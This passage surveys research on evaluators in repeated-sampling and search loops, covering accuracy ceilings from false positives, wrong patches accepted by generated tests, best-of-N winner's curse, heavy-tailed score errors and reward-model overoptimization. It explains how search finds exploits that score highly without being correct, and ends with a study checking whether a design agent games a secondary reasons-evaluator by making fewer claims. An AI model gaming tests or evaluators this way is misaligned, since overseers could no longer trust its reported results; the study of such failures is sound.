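*SWEPatchTest* (2026) measures how well such tests separate correct patches from incorrect ones, as labeled using the benchmarks' official tests. It has 619 tasks, each with a pool of patches from various agents. Wu and colleagues report that the best main configuration wrote tests that failed on the buggy program and passed on the developers' fix for 59.29% of the tasks. Its tests also accepted every correct patch in the pool and rejected every incorrect one for only 9.21% of the tasks. This standard is demanding because a single misjudged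 patch fails the task.

Wu and colleagues also discuss an experiment in which two now old models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, repeatedly revised their patches for 449 tasks against generated tests. Hidden tests then showed how many of the accepted patches were wrong.

| Model | Accepted at first | Wrong among them | Accepted after revision | Wrong among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 229 | 50 (21.8%) | 251 | 64 (25.5%) |
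| GPT-4o | 176 | 58 (33.0%) | 198 | 71 (35.9%) |

The extra search gave each model 22 more accepted patches, but most of that increase came from wrong patches. Claude's net gain was eight correct patches and 14 wrong ones, and GPT-4o's was nine correct and 13 wrong.

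## Pass-or-fail evaluators: why accuracy stops rising

Each new attempt can produce a correct candidate, but it can also produce a wrong one that the evaluator accepts. For an evaluator that only accepts or rejects, a short calculation gives the point at which accuracy levels off.

### The accuracy ceiling

On a given task, the model is right with probability p on each attempt. The evaluator accepts a correct candidate with probability t, its true acceptance rate, and a wrong one with probability f, its false positive rate. A single attempt therefore produces a candidate that is both correct and accepted with probability

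a = tp.

The evaluator accepts some wrong candidates too, so the probability that it accepts an attempt at all is

s = a + f(1 − p).

By Bayes' rule, an accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s. If the attempts are independent, this is as true of the thousandth candidate as of the first. The evaluator accepts at least one of N candidates with probability 1 − (1 − s)^N, so

accuracy after N attempts = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N).

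*Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) proves this formula for a loop that picks at random among the accepted candidates and fails if there are none. Resampling, which stops at the first accepted candidate, has the same accuracy because the candidates arrive in random order.

More attempts raise only the second factor, the chance that the loop returns anything. Once that is close to 1, accuracy levels off at its ceiling, a/s. Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *ROC-n-reroll* that this can happen quickly, since the first acceptance takes 1/s attempts on average.

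The ceiling is easier to work with as odds, the number of correct answers for each wrong one:

odds at the ceiling = p/(1 − p) × t/f.

The first term is the odds that a single attempt is right, and the evaluator multiplies those odds by t/f. Suppose the evaluator accepts every correct candidate (t = 1) and 1% of wrong ones (f = 0.01). A model that is right 5% of the time has an accuracy ceiling of about 84%, while a model that is right 0.1% of the time has a ceiling of about 9%.

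| Attempts | Coverage, p = 5% | Accuracy, p = 5% | Coverage, p = 0.1% | Accuracy, p = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 5.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 38.5% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 83.9% | 9.5% | 6.1% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 84.0% | 63.2% | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 84.0% | over 99.9% | 9.1% |

After 10,000 attempts, the weaker model has almost certainly produced a correct answer, but the loop returns a wrong one ten times out of eleven.

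Halving f to 0.5% raises that 9% to about 17%, and so does doubling p to 0.2%, because either change doubles the odds that an accepted answer is correct. In this formula, then, a better evaluator can improve accuracy as much as a better model, but the two changes have opposite effects on the number of attempts needed. The average wait for an acceptance is 91 attempts before either change. Halving f lengthens it to 167, because fewer wrong answers are accepted, while doubling p shortens it to 83.

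Adding a second, weaker model can lower the ceiling. Suppose half of the attempts come from a model with p = 5% and half from one with p = 0.1%. The weaker model contributes about 2% of the correct accepted candidates and about half of the wrong ones, so the ceiling falls from 84% to 72%. Mixing models can still help on tasks that the better one never solves. But when Iyengar mixed Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-7B on MATH problems, the gain was only 1.6 percentage points, because the two models mostly failed on the same problems.

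The gap Brown and colleagues found on MATH is related. In Iyengar's analysis of their samples, a majority vote stays near 43% while coverage reaches 98%. The formula doesn't apply directly to a majority vote, which doesn't accept or reject single candidates. But its accuracy also has a ceiling, because more votes can't help on a problem where the model's most common answer is wrong.

### Why a small trial can mislead

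With a single attempt, accuracy is tp, so the evaluator can only lower accuracy, by rejecting correct answers. In Iyengar's example from SWE-bench Verified, a language model judged a coding agent's patches. With one patch per issue, the agent solved 32.5% of the issues without the judge and 25.1% with it, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no second attempt to replace them.

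With a few attempts, false positives reduce accuracy only slightly. To bound the loss, we can compare the real evaluator with one that accepts the same correct candidates but no wrong ones. The two loops can return different results only if the real evaluator accepts at least one wrong candidate among the N, which happens with probability at most N × f. When f differs between tasks, the average loss in accuracy is at most N × E[f], where E[f] is the average false positive rate. With f = 1% and ten attempts, false positives can therefore lower accuracy by at most ten percentage points, and in the table above they lower it by less than two. At 100 attempts the limit is 100 points, so it no longer rules out any loss.

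A trial with ten attempts per task may therefore make a poor evaluator look almost perfect. Iyengar tested how well results from 32 attempts per problem predict accuracy at budgets of up to 8,192. With a simulated evaluator that had a known false positive rate, a power law fitted to the early results was off by 7.6 points on average, while the formula fitted to the same data was off by 1.9.

The formula's advantage was much smaller with real tests. On CodeContests, where the public tests served as the evaluator, the errors were 2.8 points for the power law and 2.1 for the formula. On most tasks, these tests accepted no wrong programs, so there was no ceiling below 100% that the power law could fail to predict.

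The formula also has to be applied to each problem separately. In the earlier example, the model solves one problem 2% of the time and never solves the other. With t = 1 and f = 1%, the ceilings are 67% and zero, an average of about 34%. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 1% would instead give 50%.

### Rejecting correct answers and accepting wrong ones

If f is zero, an evaluator that rejects half of all correct candidates only doubles the search time. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, says that when a loop retries until a candidate passes, rejected correct answers "cost throughput, not precision". That is strictly true only when f is zero. Otherwise, halving t also halves the odds at the ceiling, which follows from the odds form that Han also derives.

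Even so, a strict evaluator can be much better than a lenient one. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of evaluators used in training, lists error rates for a language model and a reward model, AceMath-7B-RM, that both judge mathematical answers. The ceilings below follow from those rates, assuming each rate is a share of either the correct or the wrong answers.

| Evaluator | Correct answers accepted (t) | Wrong answers accepted (f) | t/f | Ceiling, p = 5% | Ceiling, p = 50% |
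|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 83.8% | 33.6% | 2.5 | 12% | 71% |
| AceMath-7B-RM | 60.8% | 2.0% | 30 | 62% | 97% |

AceMath-7B-RM rejects nearly two in five correct answers, yet its ceiling on hard problems is five times as high. The comparison probably overstates its advantage, because the wrong answers it was tested on were correct ones that researchers had deliberately corrupted, and a model's own mistakes may be harder to spot. For this reason, Han argues for measuring f on errors from the generator that will be used.

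Wrong rejections may also be easier to notice than wrong acceptances. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), which tested coding agents on reviving old software, reports an audit of its own evaluators that found 28 defects. Of these, 24 made an evaluator reject correct work and two made it accept wrong work. In all but one case, the researchers had at first blamed the model. A strong model's unexpected failure gives researchers a reason to check the evaluator, but a wrong acceptance looks like a success, so the audit may have missed some.

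### Weak models and weak tests

If extra attempts could make up for a lack of ability, a cheap model could replace an expensive one. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) tested this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* on HumanEval, a set of short Python programming tasks. They used the original HumanEval tests as the evaluator and HumanEval+, which adds many more tests for the same tasks, as the held-out check.

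They used at least 200 programs per task from each model. The models included GPT-4o, the Llama 3.1 family, Cohere's Command models and older ones such as Code Llama, CodeGen and Vicuna. Command Light needed 1,000 programs per task because it often produced none that passed. They also ran the comparison on MBPP, another set of simple Python tasks, with at least 50 programs per task.

For each model, they estimated an accuracy ceiling, which is the probability that a program that passed the original tests would also pass the extended ones. Weaker models had lower ceilings, in a nearly linear relationship that held across model families and on both benchmarks. For many of the weaker models, the ceiling was below GPT-4o's accuracy with a single attempt, so with these tests, no number of attempts would let them catch up.

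One of the wrong programs shows how this happens. The task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A CodeGen model wrote a program that also rounded every number down to an integer. The original tests contained only integers, so the program passed.

Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. On 70 of the 150 HumanEval tasks in the analysis, fewer than 90% of the accepted programs were correct, and strong and weak models differed more on these tasks. The formula predicts this because when f is zero, every model that can solve a task at all has a ceiling of 100%.

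It also shows how good an evaluator a weak model would need to match a strong one. Suppose the weak model is right 20% of the time and the strong one 80%. Their odds of being right are 1 to 4 and 4 to 1, so the weak model can match a single attempt by the strong one only if t/f is at least 16. An evaluator that accepts every correct program must then accept no more than about 6% of wrong ones.

In a second experiment, Stroebl and colleagues asked how many attempts are worth making if wrong answers do harm. An accepted program earned one point if it was correct and lost 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8 points if it was wrong. If no program passed, the score was zero. There was no penalty for the attempts themselves. The researchers shuffled the 200 programs for each task 1,000 times and calculated the average score for every limit on the number of attempts.

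When the penalty for a wrong program was four points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models shown, which came from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. When the penalty was high enough, the best choice was to make no attempts. The exact limits depend on the model. The false share rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama and Command models, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

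Some of the programs Stroebl and colleagues counted as wrong were only debatably wrong. HumanEval tasks often don't specify what to do with unusual input such as an empty list, and some programs failed the extended tests only because they were too slow. They also acknowledge that they studied only coding, with tests written by people, and that different prompts or leaked benchmark problems could have affected the results. They didn't try to improve programs that had passed or to make the samples more varied, and they have no evidence of how much harm wrong programs do in practice.

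### Why later acceptances are less reliable

The false share rises only when many tasks are counted together. On a single task it stays constant, because under the formula an accepted candidate is correct with probability a/s however many attempts came before it. Across tasks it rises because the loop stops working on a task once it has an accepted candidate. Easy tasks drop out first, so the remaining attempts go to tasks on which the model is rarely right.

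Stroebl and colleagues describe this with a simple model of Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They treat 58% of the tasks as easy, with an 87% chance of success per attempt, and the other 42% as hard, with a 13% chance. The evaluator accepts every correct program and 25% of wrong ones, on both easy and hard tasks. These numbers give the following results for each attempt.

| Attempt | Tasks still open | Easy tasks among them | False share of programs accepted on this attempt | Correct programs accepted per wrong one |
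|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 58% | 16% | 5.1 |
| 2 | 33% | 17% | 42% | 1.4 |
| 3 | 18% | 3% | 58% | 0.7 |
| 4 | 12% | 0.5% | 62% | 0.6 |

The evaluator is as good on the fourth attempt as on the first, but by then almost every open task is hard. The last column also shows when to stop. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, the second attempt is worth making but the third is not. If it does four times as much harm, only the first attempt is worth making. If it does ten times as much, even the first attempt does more harm than good on average.

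A similar problem arises when developers use accepted solutions as training data, since larger numbers of attempts bring in solutions to harder problems. Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Mining or Synthesis?*, call it false-positive amplification. They assume that the evaluator accepts every correct solution, which makes the false share

f(1 − p) / (p + f(1 − p)).

This is one minus the accuracy ceiling, and it grows as p falls. Now suppose a problem gets its first accepted solution on attempt N. A rough estimate of its acceptance rate is 1/N. Solving for p and putting the result into the formula gives an estimated false share of

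f(N − 1) / (1 − f)

for N up to 1/f, and 100% beyond that. With f = 1%, it is 9% if the first acceptance comes on attempt 10 and 49% on attempt 50. One acceptance is very little evidence about p, so these figures are crude. Rao and colleagues also prove, however, that the expected false share rises with N when one takes the uncertainty about p into account.

Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each problem in a set of mathematics problems, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get both an accepted and a rejected solution. Three people with PhDs in mathematics checked 100 accepted solutions from each group, without knowing which group each came from. Two language models checked 1,000 from each group.

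| Share of accepted solutions judged wrong | 2 attempts | 3–4 attempts | 5–8 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematicians | 28.0% | 35.0% | 49.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 11.8% | 18.4% | 24.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 6.7% | 9.5% | 12.6% |

With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be due to chance, but the difference between 28% and 49% probably isn't. Both language models' grades showed the same trend, though even the stricter model marked only about half as many solutions wrong as the mathematicians did.

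Many of these solutions probably had the right final answer. The study was designed to catch lucky guesses, in which the answer is right but the reasoning doesn't support it. For someone who needs only the answer, the false share would be much lower. We also can't tell from the results how much of the increase is due to a lower p, since the evaluator's false positive rate may be higher on hard problems.

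In another experiment, Rao and colleagues deliberately changed the reference answer to "0" for 20% of the problems and had Llama-3.1-8B generate solutions. The model matched a corrupted answer 4.3% of the time with two attempts per problem and 28.1% of the time with 16. If attempts were independent and had the same chance of a match on every problem, the rate would have risen from 4.3% to about 30%, so the increase is close to what repeated sampling alone would produce.

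### Two rates that can move in opposite directions

Researchers use "false positive rate" for both f and the false share, which is the share of accepted candidates that are wrong. When Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have higher false positive rates, they mean the false share.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* appeared at ICLR in 2026, but its strongest model, GPT-4o, is now old. Iyengar has since reanalysed the programs that Stroebl and colleagues released, measuring f, the false positive rate itself. On HumanEval, f rose with model strength, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. Across 17 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and f was 0.97, where 1 would mean the same order. The pattern was similar on MBPP, and on CodeContests with programs from other models.

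This is a different result from the same programs, although Iyengar presents it as a replication. Both results can be true. Suppose a weak model is right 10% of the time and the tests accept 1.5% of its wrong programs, while a strong model is right 90% of the time and the tests accept 31% of its wrong programs. If the tests accept every correct program, about 12% of the weak model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with about 3% of the strong model's. The strong model's wrong programs are far more likely to pass, but it writes so few of them that its accepted programs are more reliable.

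Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, tested a different kind of evaluator on newer models by having 15 language models judge one another's answers to problems in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. When Qwen2.5-72B judged mathematics, its false positive rate, the share of wrong solutions it accepted, was 32% for the weaker Llama-3.1-8B and 83% for the stronger Qwen3-32B. The researchers compared all models on problems that each had got wrong at least once, so the gap does not simply reflect stronger models making their mistakes on harder problems.

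They attribute the difference to the kind of mistake the models make. Weak models often contradict themselves, which a judge can notice, whereas strong models tend to make one early error, such as a missed case, and then reason consistently from it.

So f may not stay the same when the model improves. Doubling p on a hard task nearly doubles the odds at the ceiling only if the new model's mistakes are as easy to catch as the old one's. With a false positive rate of 83%, an evaluator can multiply the odds by at most 1.2, so it is almost useless for choosing among Qwen3-32B's answers. Iyengar found that adjusting the passing score for each model removed this effect for evaluators that give scores, but a fixed set of tests has no passing score to adjust.

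The same pattern can help weak models. Zhou and colleagues used GPT-4o to filter 64 answers per problem from Gemma2-9B and from the larger Gemma2-27B. On 181 fairly easy mathematics problems, the larger model's lead shrank from 10.3 percentage points to 2.5, because GPT-4o caught more of the smaller model's mistakes. Across whole problem sets, filtering typically closed 30% to 50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model. In one case study, a weak model with a strong evaluator matched a strong model working alone, with fewer tokens. In Stroebl and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, weak models failed to catch up because the HumanEval tests let too many of their mistakes through.

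## Graded scores: what picking the maximum selects

An evaluator that only accepts or rejects treats all accepted candidates alike. When the evaluator gives scores and the loop keeps the highest-scoring candidate, a wrong candidate with a high enough score beats every correct one. As the number of candidates N grows, the winner comes from a smaller fraction at the top of the score distribution. With 10,000 candidates, that fraction is on average the top 0.01%, so how well the evaluator ranks the rest hardly matters.

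An evaluator can therefore look good overall and still be useless for selection. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) gives an example with four answers to one prompt. The best has a true quality of 0.90, but a language model acting as judge gives all four the same top score. The loop has to pick at random, so the expected quality is only 0.74. The same judge could agree well with reference ratings across many prompts, for instance by giving low scores wherever all the answers are poor.

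### Bell-shaped errors and the optimizer's curse

Suppose a candidate's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both follow a bell curve (a normal distribution) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Then

expected true quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error)).

If quality and luck have equal variances, each accounts for half of a score on average. The highest-scoring of 100 candidates has an average score of 3.5 and an average true quality of 1.8. With 10,000 candidates, those averages rise to 5.4 and 2.7. Searching more candidates therefore improves the winner, but it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its true quality.

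Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, gave this overrating its name. They were writing about business decisions, in which someone estimates the value of several options and picks the highest. With three equally good options and errors with a standard deviation of 1, the chosen option turns out 0.85 worse than its estimate on average. In a later correction, Smith and Winkler (2007) report that this disappointment falls to 0.54 when the true values are one standard deviation apart, and to 0.07 when they are three apart. (The original paper had given 0.22 and zero.)

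The chosen option's score overstates its value most when the options are equally good, which is when the choice makes no difference. The curse therefore means that the estimate is too high, not that the choice was bad. In this model, no other rule does better than picking the highest score.

The effect is large in some current systems. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen models rewrite their own instructions, with four rewrites per round. The loop kept the best rewrite if it beat the current instruction on a fixed set of questions. With 16 questions in the set, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 percentage points higher on them than on held-out questions. With 256 questions, the gap was 1 to 5 points. Using more questions led to better instructions on TREC, a question-classification task, but not on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems.

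Hu and Tang also describe a case in which noise alone makes additional search harmful. Suppose every proposed change makes the program slightly worse, by the same amount, and the loop uses new questions each round. The loop accepts a change whenever noise raises its score by more than the harm lowers it, which happens more often with more candidates per round. Performance declines while every accepted change looks like an improvement. This case is extreme, but in their runs only 4% to 39% of the rewrites after the first were real improvements.

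### One exploit in 10,000

We can add one flaw to the first example by giving each attempt a 1 in 10,000 chance of being an exploit that gets the top score but has a true quality of 0, the same as an average attempt. An exploit is selected whenever one appears, which happens with probability 1 − 0.9999^N in N attempts.

| Candidates | Winner's true quality, no exploit | Chance that the exploit wins | Winner's true quality, with exploit |
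|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.09 | 0.1% | 1.09 |
| 100 | 1.77 | 1.0% | 1.76 |
| 1,000 | 2.29 | 9.5% | 2.07 |
| 10,000 | 2.72 | 63.2% | 1.00 |
| 100,000 | 3.10 | over 99.9% | 0.00 |

At 100 candidates, the flaw is almost impossible to notice. Expected quality peaks around 900 candidates, when the exploit still appears in fewer than one search in ten. By 100,000 candidates, the loop does no better than a single attempt.

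The two evaluators give identical scores to 99.99% of candidates, so a test of average accuracy wouldn't distinguish them. The flaw would also do little harm in a loop that only accepts or rejects candidates. If a model is right 5% of the time and the evaluator accepts every correct answer and 0.01% of wrong ones, the accuracy ceiling is 99.8%. The exploit does so much damage here because it scores higher than every other candidate.

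### Thin and heavy tails

Both examples add an error to the true quality, but more search leads to opposite results. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves when each result occurs. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) In two of its theorems, the score is again true quality plus an independent error, and the loop keeps only candidates that score above a threshold. The effect of raising the threshold depends on the tail of the error distribution, or how quickly larger errors become rarer.

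The tail is thin enough if the chance of an error above x + 1, divided by the chance of one above x, goes to zero as x grows. A bell curve meets this condition. The average true quality of the selected candidates then rises without limit, as long as quality itself has no upper limit. A tail is heavy if large errors become rare more slowly than exponentially. If the error has a heavy tail and quality has a sufficiently lighter one, the average quality of the selected candidates falls back to that of an unselected candidate. (This theorem also needs a mild regularity condition.)

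For example, suppose a candidate passes if its score, which is its quality plus an error, exceeds 10. A candidate of quality 1 needs an error above 9, and a candidate of quality 0 needs an error above 10. If errors are normally distributed with standard deviation 1, the better candidate is about 15,000 times as likely to pass. If the chance of an error above x instead shrinks like 1/x³, it is only about 1.4 times as likely to pass. Quality then has almost no effect on which candidates pass, because a high score is most likely to come from a huge error.

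The exploit in the second example behaves like a heavy tail over the range of scores that the search can reach, because a one in 10,000 chance of an enormous error is far higher than it would be under a bell curve. Strictly speaking, a score with a maximum can't have a heavy tail.

Even when errors have thin tails, selecting for higher scores can stop improving quality if the error depends on quality. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which quality follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1. The evaluator makes bell-shaped errors with standard deviation 2 on candidates with quality between −1 and 1, and scores all others exactly. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but a score above 6 is about a million times more likely to come from a candidate in that middle range than from one with quality above 6. Kwa and colleagues say that average quality goes to 0 as the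 score threshold rises. By the reasoning above, it should go to 1, because within the middle range, candidates with quality near 1 are the most likely to get a very high score. In either case, average quality stops improving.

They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, scored 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model, and the scores looked roughly bell-shaped. A targeted search for high-scoring strings also found nothing extreme, though it could cover only a tiny fraction of possible strings. These results are some evidence for thin tails, but they can't rule out rare exploits, because a sample of 16,000 has only about a 15% chance of containing an exploit that occurs once in 100,000 texts.

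### The ROC curve near its origin

When answers are either right or wrong, the top of the score range determines a ceiling like the one for pass-or-fail evaluators. Dorner and colleagues derive this ceiling from the evaluator's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Each passing score gives the evaluator a true acceptance rate t and a false positive rate f, and the ROC curve plots t against f across all passing scores. It runs from the origin, where nothing passes, to the opposite corner, where everything passes.

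As before, resampling returns a correct answer with odds of p/(1 − p) × t/f, where p is the model's success rate on a single attempt. Raising the passing score moves the loop towards the origin. If t and f both shrink to zero there, t/f approaches the slope of the curve at the origin, m, and accuracy approaches

mp / (mp + 1 − p).

Best-of-N has no passing score, but adding candidates has an effect similar to raising one, because the selected answer has to outscore more of them. Dorner and colleagues prove that accuracy approaches the same limit in both cases. For a model that is right 20% of the time, a slope of 4 gives a limit of 50%, and a slope of 36 gives 90%. If some correct answers outscore every wrong one, accuracy approaches 100%. If only wrong answers get the highest scores, the slope and the limit are both zero.

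At small budgets, the rest of the curve matters much more. Going from one candidate to the best of two raises accuracy by

p(1 − p)(2A − 1),

where A is the area under the ROC curve, or the probability that a random correct answer outscores a random wrong one. Two evaluators with the same area give the same result for N = 2, even if their slopes at the origin are completely different. An evaluator that ranks everything perfectly except for one wrong answer in 10,000, which it puts at the top, has an area of 0.9999. It looks almost perfect at small N, but accuracy eventually falls to zero.

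Dorner and colleagues prove a general version. For any evaluator whose best-of-N accuracy levels off below 100%, and any limit on N, there are two other evaluators with almost the same accuracy at every N up to that limit. As N grows further, the accuracy of one goes to zero and the accuracy of the other goes to 100%. If a higher score is known to always mean a higher chance of being correct, accuracy can't fall as N grows, but it may still rise to 100%. A forecast like Iyengar's therefore relies on an assumption about the evaluator that a small trial can't confirm.

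To test their formulas, Dorner and colleagues drew 1,000 answers to each of a few GSM8K questions and had language models score them from 0 to 10. They estimated ROC curves from the scores and used the curves to predict accuracy at different budgets. The predictions were very close to the measured accuracy. This confirms the formulas, but it doesn't show that one could forecast accuracy from a small sample, because they used the same answers to estimate the curves and to measure accuracy. On one question, best-of-N accuracy was almost the same for several evaluators up to N = 3, but differed between them at larger N.

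Similarly, when Qwen3-1.7B answered the full GSM8K test set, Qwen3-4B and the much larger Qwen3-32B were equally good evaluators at small budgets, but a clear gap opened between them at larger ones. On both GSM8K and MATH500, a set of 500 harder problems, resampling beat best-of-N for the same average number of samples, but this advantage disappeared as the budget grew.

### Reward models that reward too much search

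Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the classic measurements of a score that stops tracking quality in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings were too expensive for large experiments, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the "gold" scores instead. They trained smaller reward models on its preferences, used those models to select answers, and checked the selected answers' gold scores. With more search, the gold score first rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

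They measured the amount of search by how far selection moves the output away from the model's usual output. For best-of-N, an answer that outscores a share u of the model's answers becomes N × u^(N−1) times as likely as before. The average logarithm of this factor over the selected answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the base model:

KL = log N − (N − 1)/N.

This grows slowly. It is about 5.9 for 1,000 candidates and 10.0 for 60,000. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

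gold score = d(α − βd),

where α describes the initial gain and β how quickly it reverses. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back where it started at twice that distance. The researchers chose this formula from runs with up to 1,000 candidates, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

Larger reward models had a smaller β, so the decline was less severe. A generator with 6 billion parameters started from better answers than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between the two reward models' scores was also nearly the same for both generators. In this experiment, the evaluator determined how much search was useful, though two generator sizes are not much evidence.

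Independent bell-shaped errors can't explain the decline, since they only slow the improvement. Gao and colleagues think that search led to answers unlike those the reward model learned from. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model might keep rewarding length after extra length stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues also suspect that errors depended on quality, because the scores of the open reward models they tested seemed to have thin tails.

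These experiments used models from the GPT-3 family, but later work found similar curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) covers methods that train a language model directly on preferences, without a separate reward model. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning, d(α − β log d), also fitted the results of these methods, with half the error of a quadratic curve.

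Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much search a given amount of training data can support. They trained reward models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons from a larger gold model with 70 billion parameters, then used them to select among up to 8,192 answers per prompt. The highest gold score grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only about 40%. Growth with log M fitted almost as well in most settings, so the exact form is uncertain, but much faster growth fitted badly.

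In the theoretical model, the achievable gain is roughly proportional to √(min{log M, K}), where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL divergence. For best-of-N, K is about log N − 1, so the useful number of candidates grows at most in proportion to M. Sampling more candidates than that can't make up for what the evaluator hasn't learned.

### Discarding the right answer halfway

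Best-of-N scores only finished answers. A search can also score partial solutions and extend the most promising ones, but then an evaluator error can remove a correct solution before the model has finished it. Yu, Li and Wang (2025) studied this in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, using two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath. After each step, an evaluator ranked the partial solutions. The search kept the highest-ranked ones, and the model wrote eight continuations of each.

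The researchers then compared coverage with that of plain sampling for the same number of finished solutions. One of their evaluators estimated the chance that a partial solution would lead to a correct answer. The table shows the results for this evaluator with DeepSeekMath on the MATH benchmark.

| Problems | Lead of guided search, 1 solution | Lead of guided search, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|
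| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 points | −3.1 points |
| Level 3 | +21.3 points | −15.6 points |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 points | −23.9 points |
| Level 5, with none in the training data | +1.2 points | −32.8 points |

Guided search was ahead everywhere with one solution but behind everywhere with 32, most of all on hard and unfamiliar problems. It fell behind even though it probably used much more computation, since it wrote about eight continuations for each one it kept.

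Yu and colleagues traced most of these failures to the evaluator. They took partial solutions from unsuccessful searches and had the model complete each one several times to see whether it could still reach the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failures, the search at some step produced partial solutions that could succeed and discarded all of them. In the rest, the generator at some step produced no partial solutions that could succeed.

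Comparing coverage favours plain sampling, because a user still needs an evaluator to pick a correct solution from the 32. But if the evaluator chooses wrongly, the correct solution is still in the pool for a better evaluator to find, whereas guided search may never produce it.

### Why evolution can press harder than sampling

In best-of-N, every attempt starts from scratch, so an exploit that occurs once in 10,000 attempts stays that rare, whereas in evolutionary search, descendants inherit whatever raised their parent's score. Suppose an exploit needs two changes, each of which occurs in one attempt in 1,000, and the first change alone raises the score. Independent sampling needs about a million attempts to produce both changes together. An evolutionary search that always builds on its best candidate needs about 2,000 attempts, 1,000 for each change.

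The same calculation applies to a correct solution that needs two changes, but small improvements in score may lead to an exploit more easily, as they did with Sims's falling towers. Further changes can then refine the exploit, while a sampler that finds a crude version can find a better one only by chance.

Errors from lucky scores can also build up over the rounds. In Hu and Tang's experiments with 16 questions, a change accepted in the first round overstated its real gain by 9.1 points on average. After 11 to 20 rounds, the current instruction's score was 13.6 points too high. That is much less than if each round had added 9.1 points, perhaps because a lucky score is hard for the next candidate to beat, a possible mechanism Hu and Tang call lock-in. Lock-in would slow the growth of the error, but it could also keep a lucky instruction in place when a better one comes along.

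Gao and colleagues found a related difference between best-of-N and reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts a model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. The KL divergence grew roughly with log N in best-of-N but with the square of the number of steps in reinforcement learning, because each step starts from the model the last one produced. Like evolutionary search, reinforcement learning builds on earlier successes, but it also changes the generator itself, which evolutionary search usually doesn't.

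### Measuring search pressure

The number of candidates is an obvious measure of search pressure, but it ignores whether later candidates build on earlier ones. KL divergence accounts for that and works well within a single method. Gao and colleagues point out that it is a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed a far larger KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain and a similar decline.

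KL divergence also doesn't measure how much a search relies on exploits. In the example with one exploit in 10,000, best-of-100 returns the exploit 1% of the time and has a KL divergence of 3.6. A model that produced the exploit 1% of the time and otherwise behaved as before would have a KL divergence of 0.036. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the scores have a heavy tail, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero.

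Animal breeders measure selection pressure by the selection differential, S, which is how far the selected parents' average exceeds their generation's. If a share h² of the variation is heritable, the next generation improves by h² × S. Hu and Tang apply this to search, with h² as the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences. For the best of 10,000 normally distributed scores, S is about 3.9 standard deviations. When Hu and Tang picked the best rewrite in each round by its score on only 16 questions, its real advantage over the round's average was between 1% and 51% of its measured advantage, depending on the model and task. This measure separates the strength of selection from the quality of the evaluator, but it can also miss an exploit that hasn't yet appeared.

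Many loops add several scores together, and then the pressure on each one also depends on its weight. Lee, Kim and Park (2026), in *When Can You Trust an Agent's Own Verifier?*, studied an agent that designs machine-learning systems and gives reasons for its choices. A second evaluator checks the reasons. If the agent says that a certain input matters, for example, the evaluator removes that input, retrains the system and sees whether accuracy drops. The search maximises accuracy plus a weight λ times the score for the reasons. Lee and colleagues define the pressure ratio as

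ρ = average of (λ × score for the reasons) / standard deviation of accuracy.

In the original system, ρ was between 0.007 and 0.089, so the second score had almost no influence on the search. If the agent didn't exploit the second evaluator under these conditions, that isn't evidence of how robust the evaluator is. Lee and colleagues count such an evaluator as untested.

They then raised λ until ρ was above 40. The second score was an average over the agent's claims, so the agent could have raised it by making fewer, safer claims. It didn't do this, although it shortened its lists when told to. Each run had fewer than 20 rounds, and the feedback didn't mention the number of claims, so the search may not have found the loophole.

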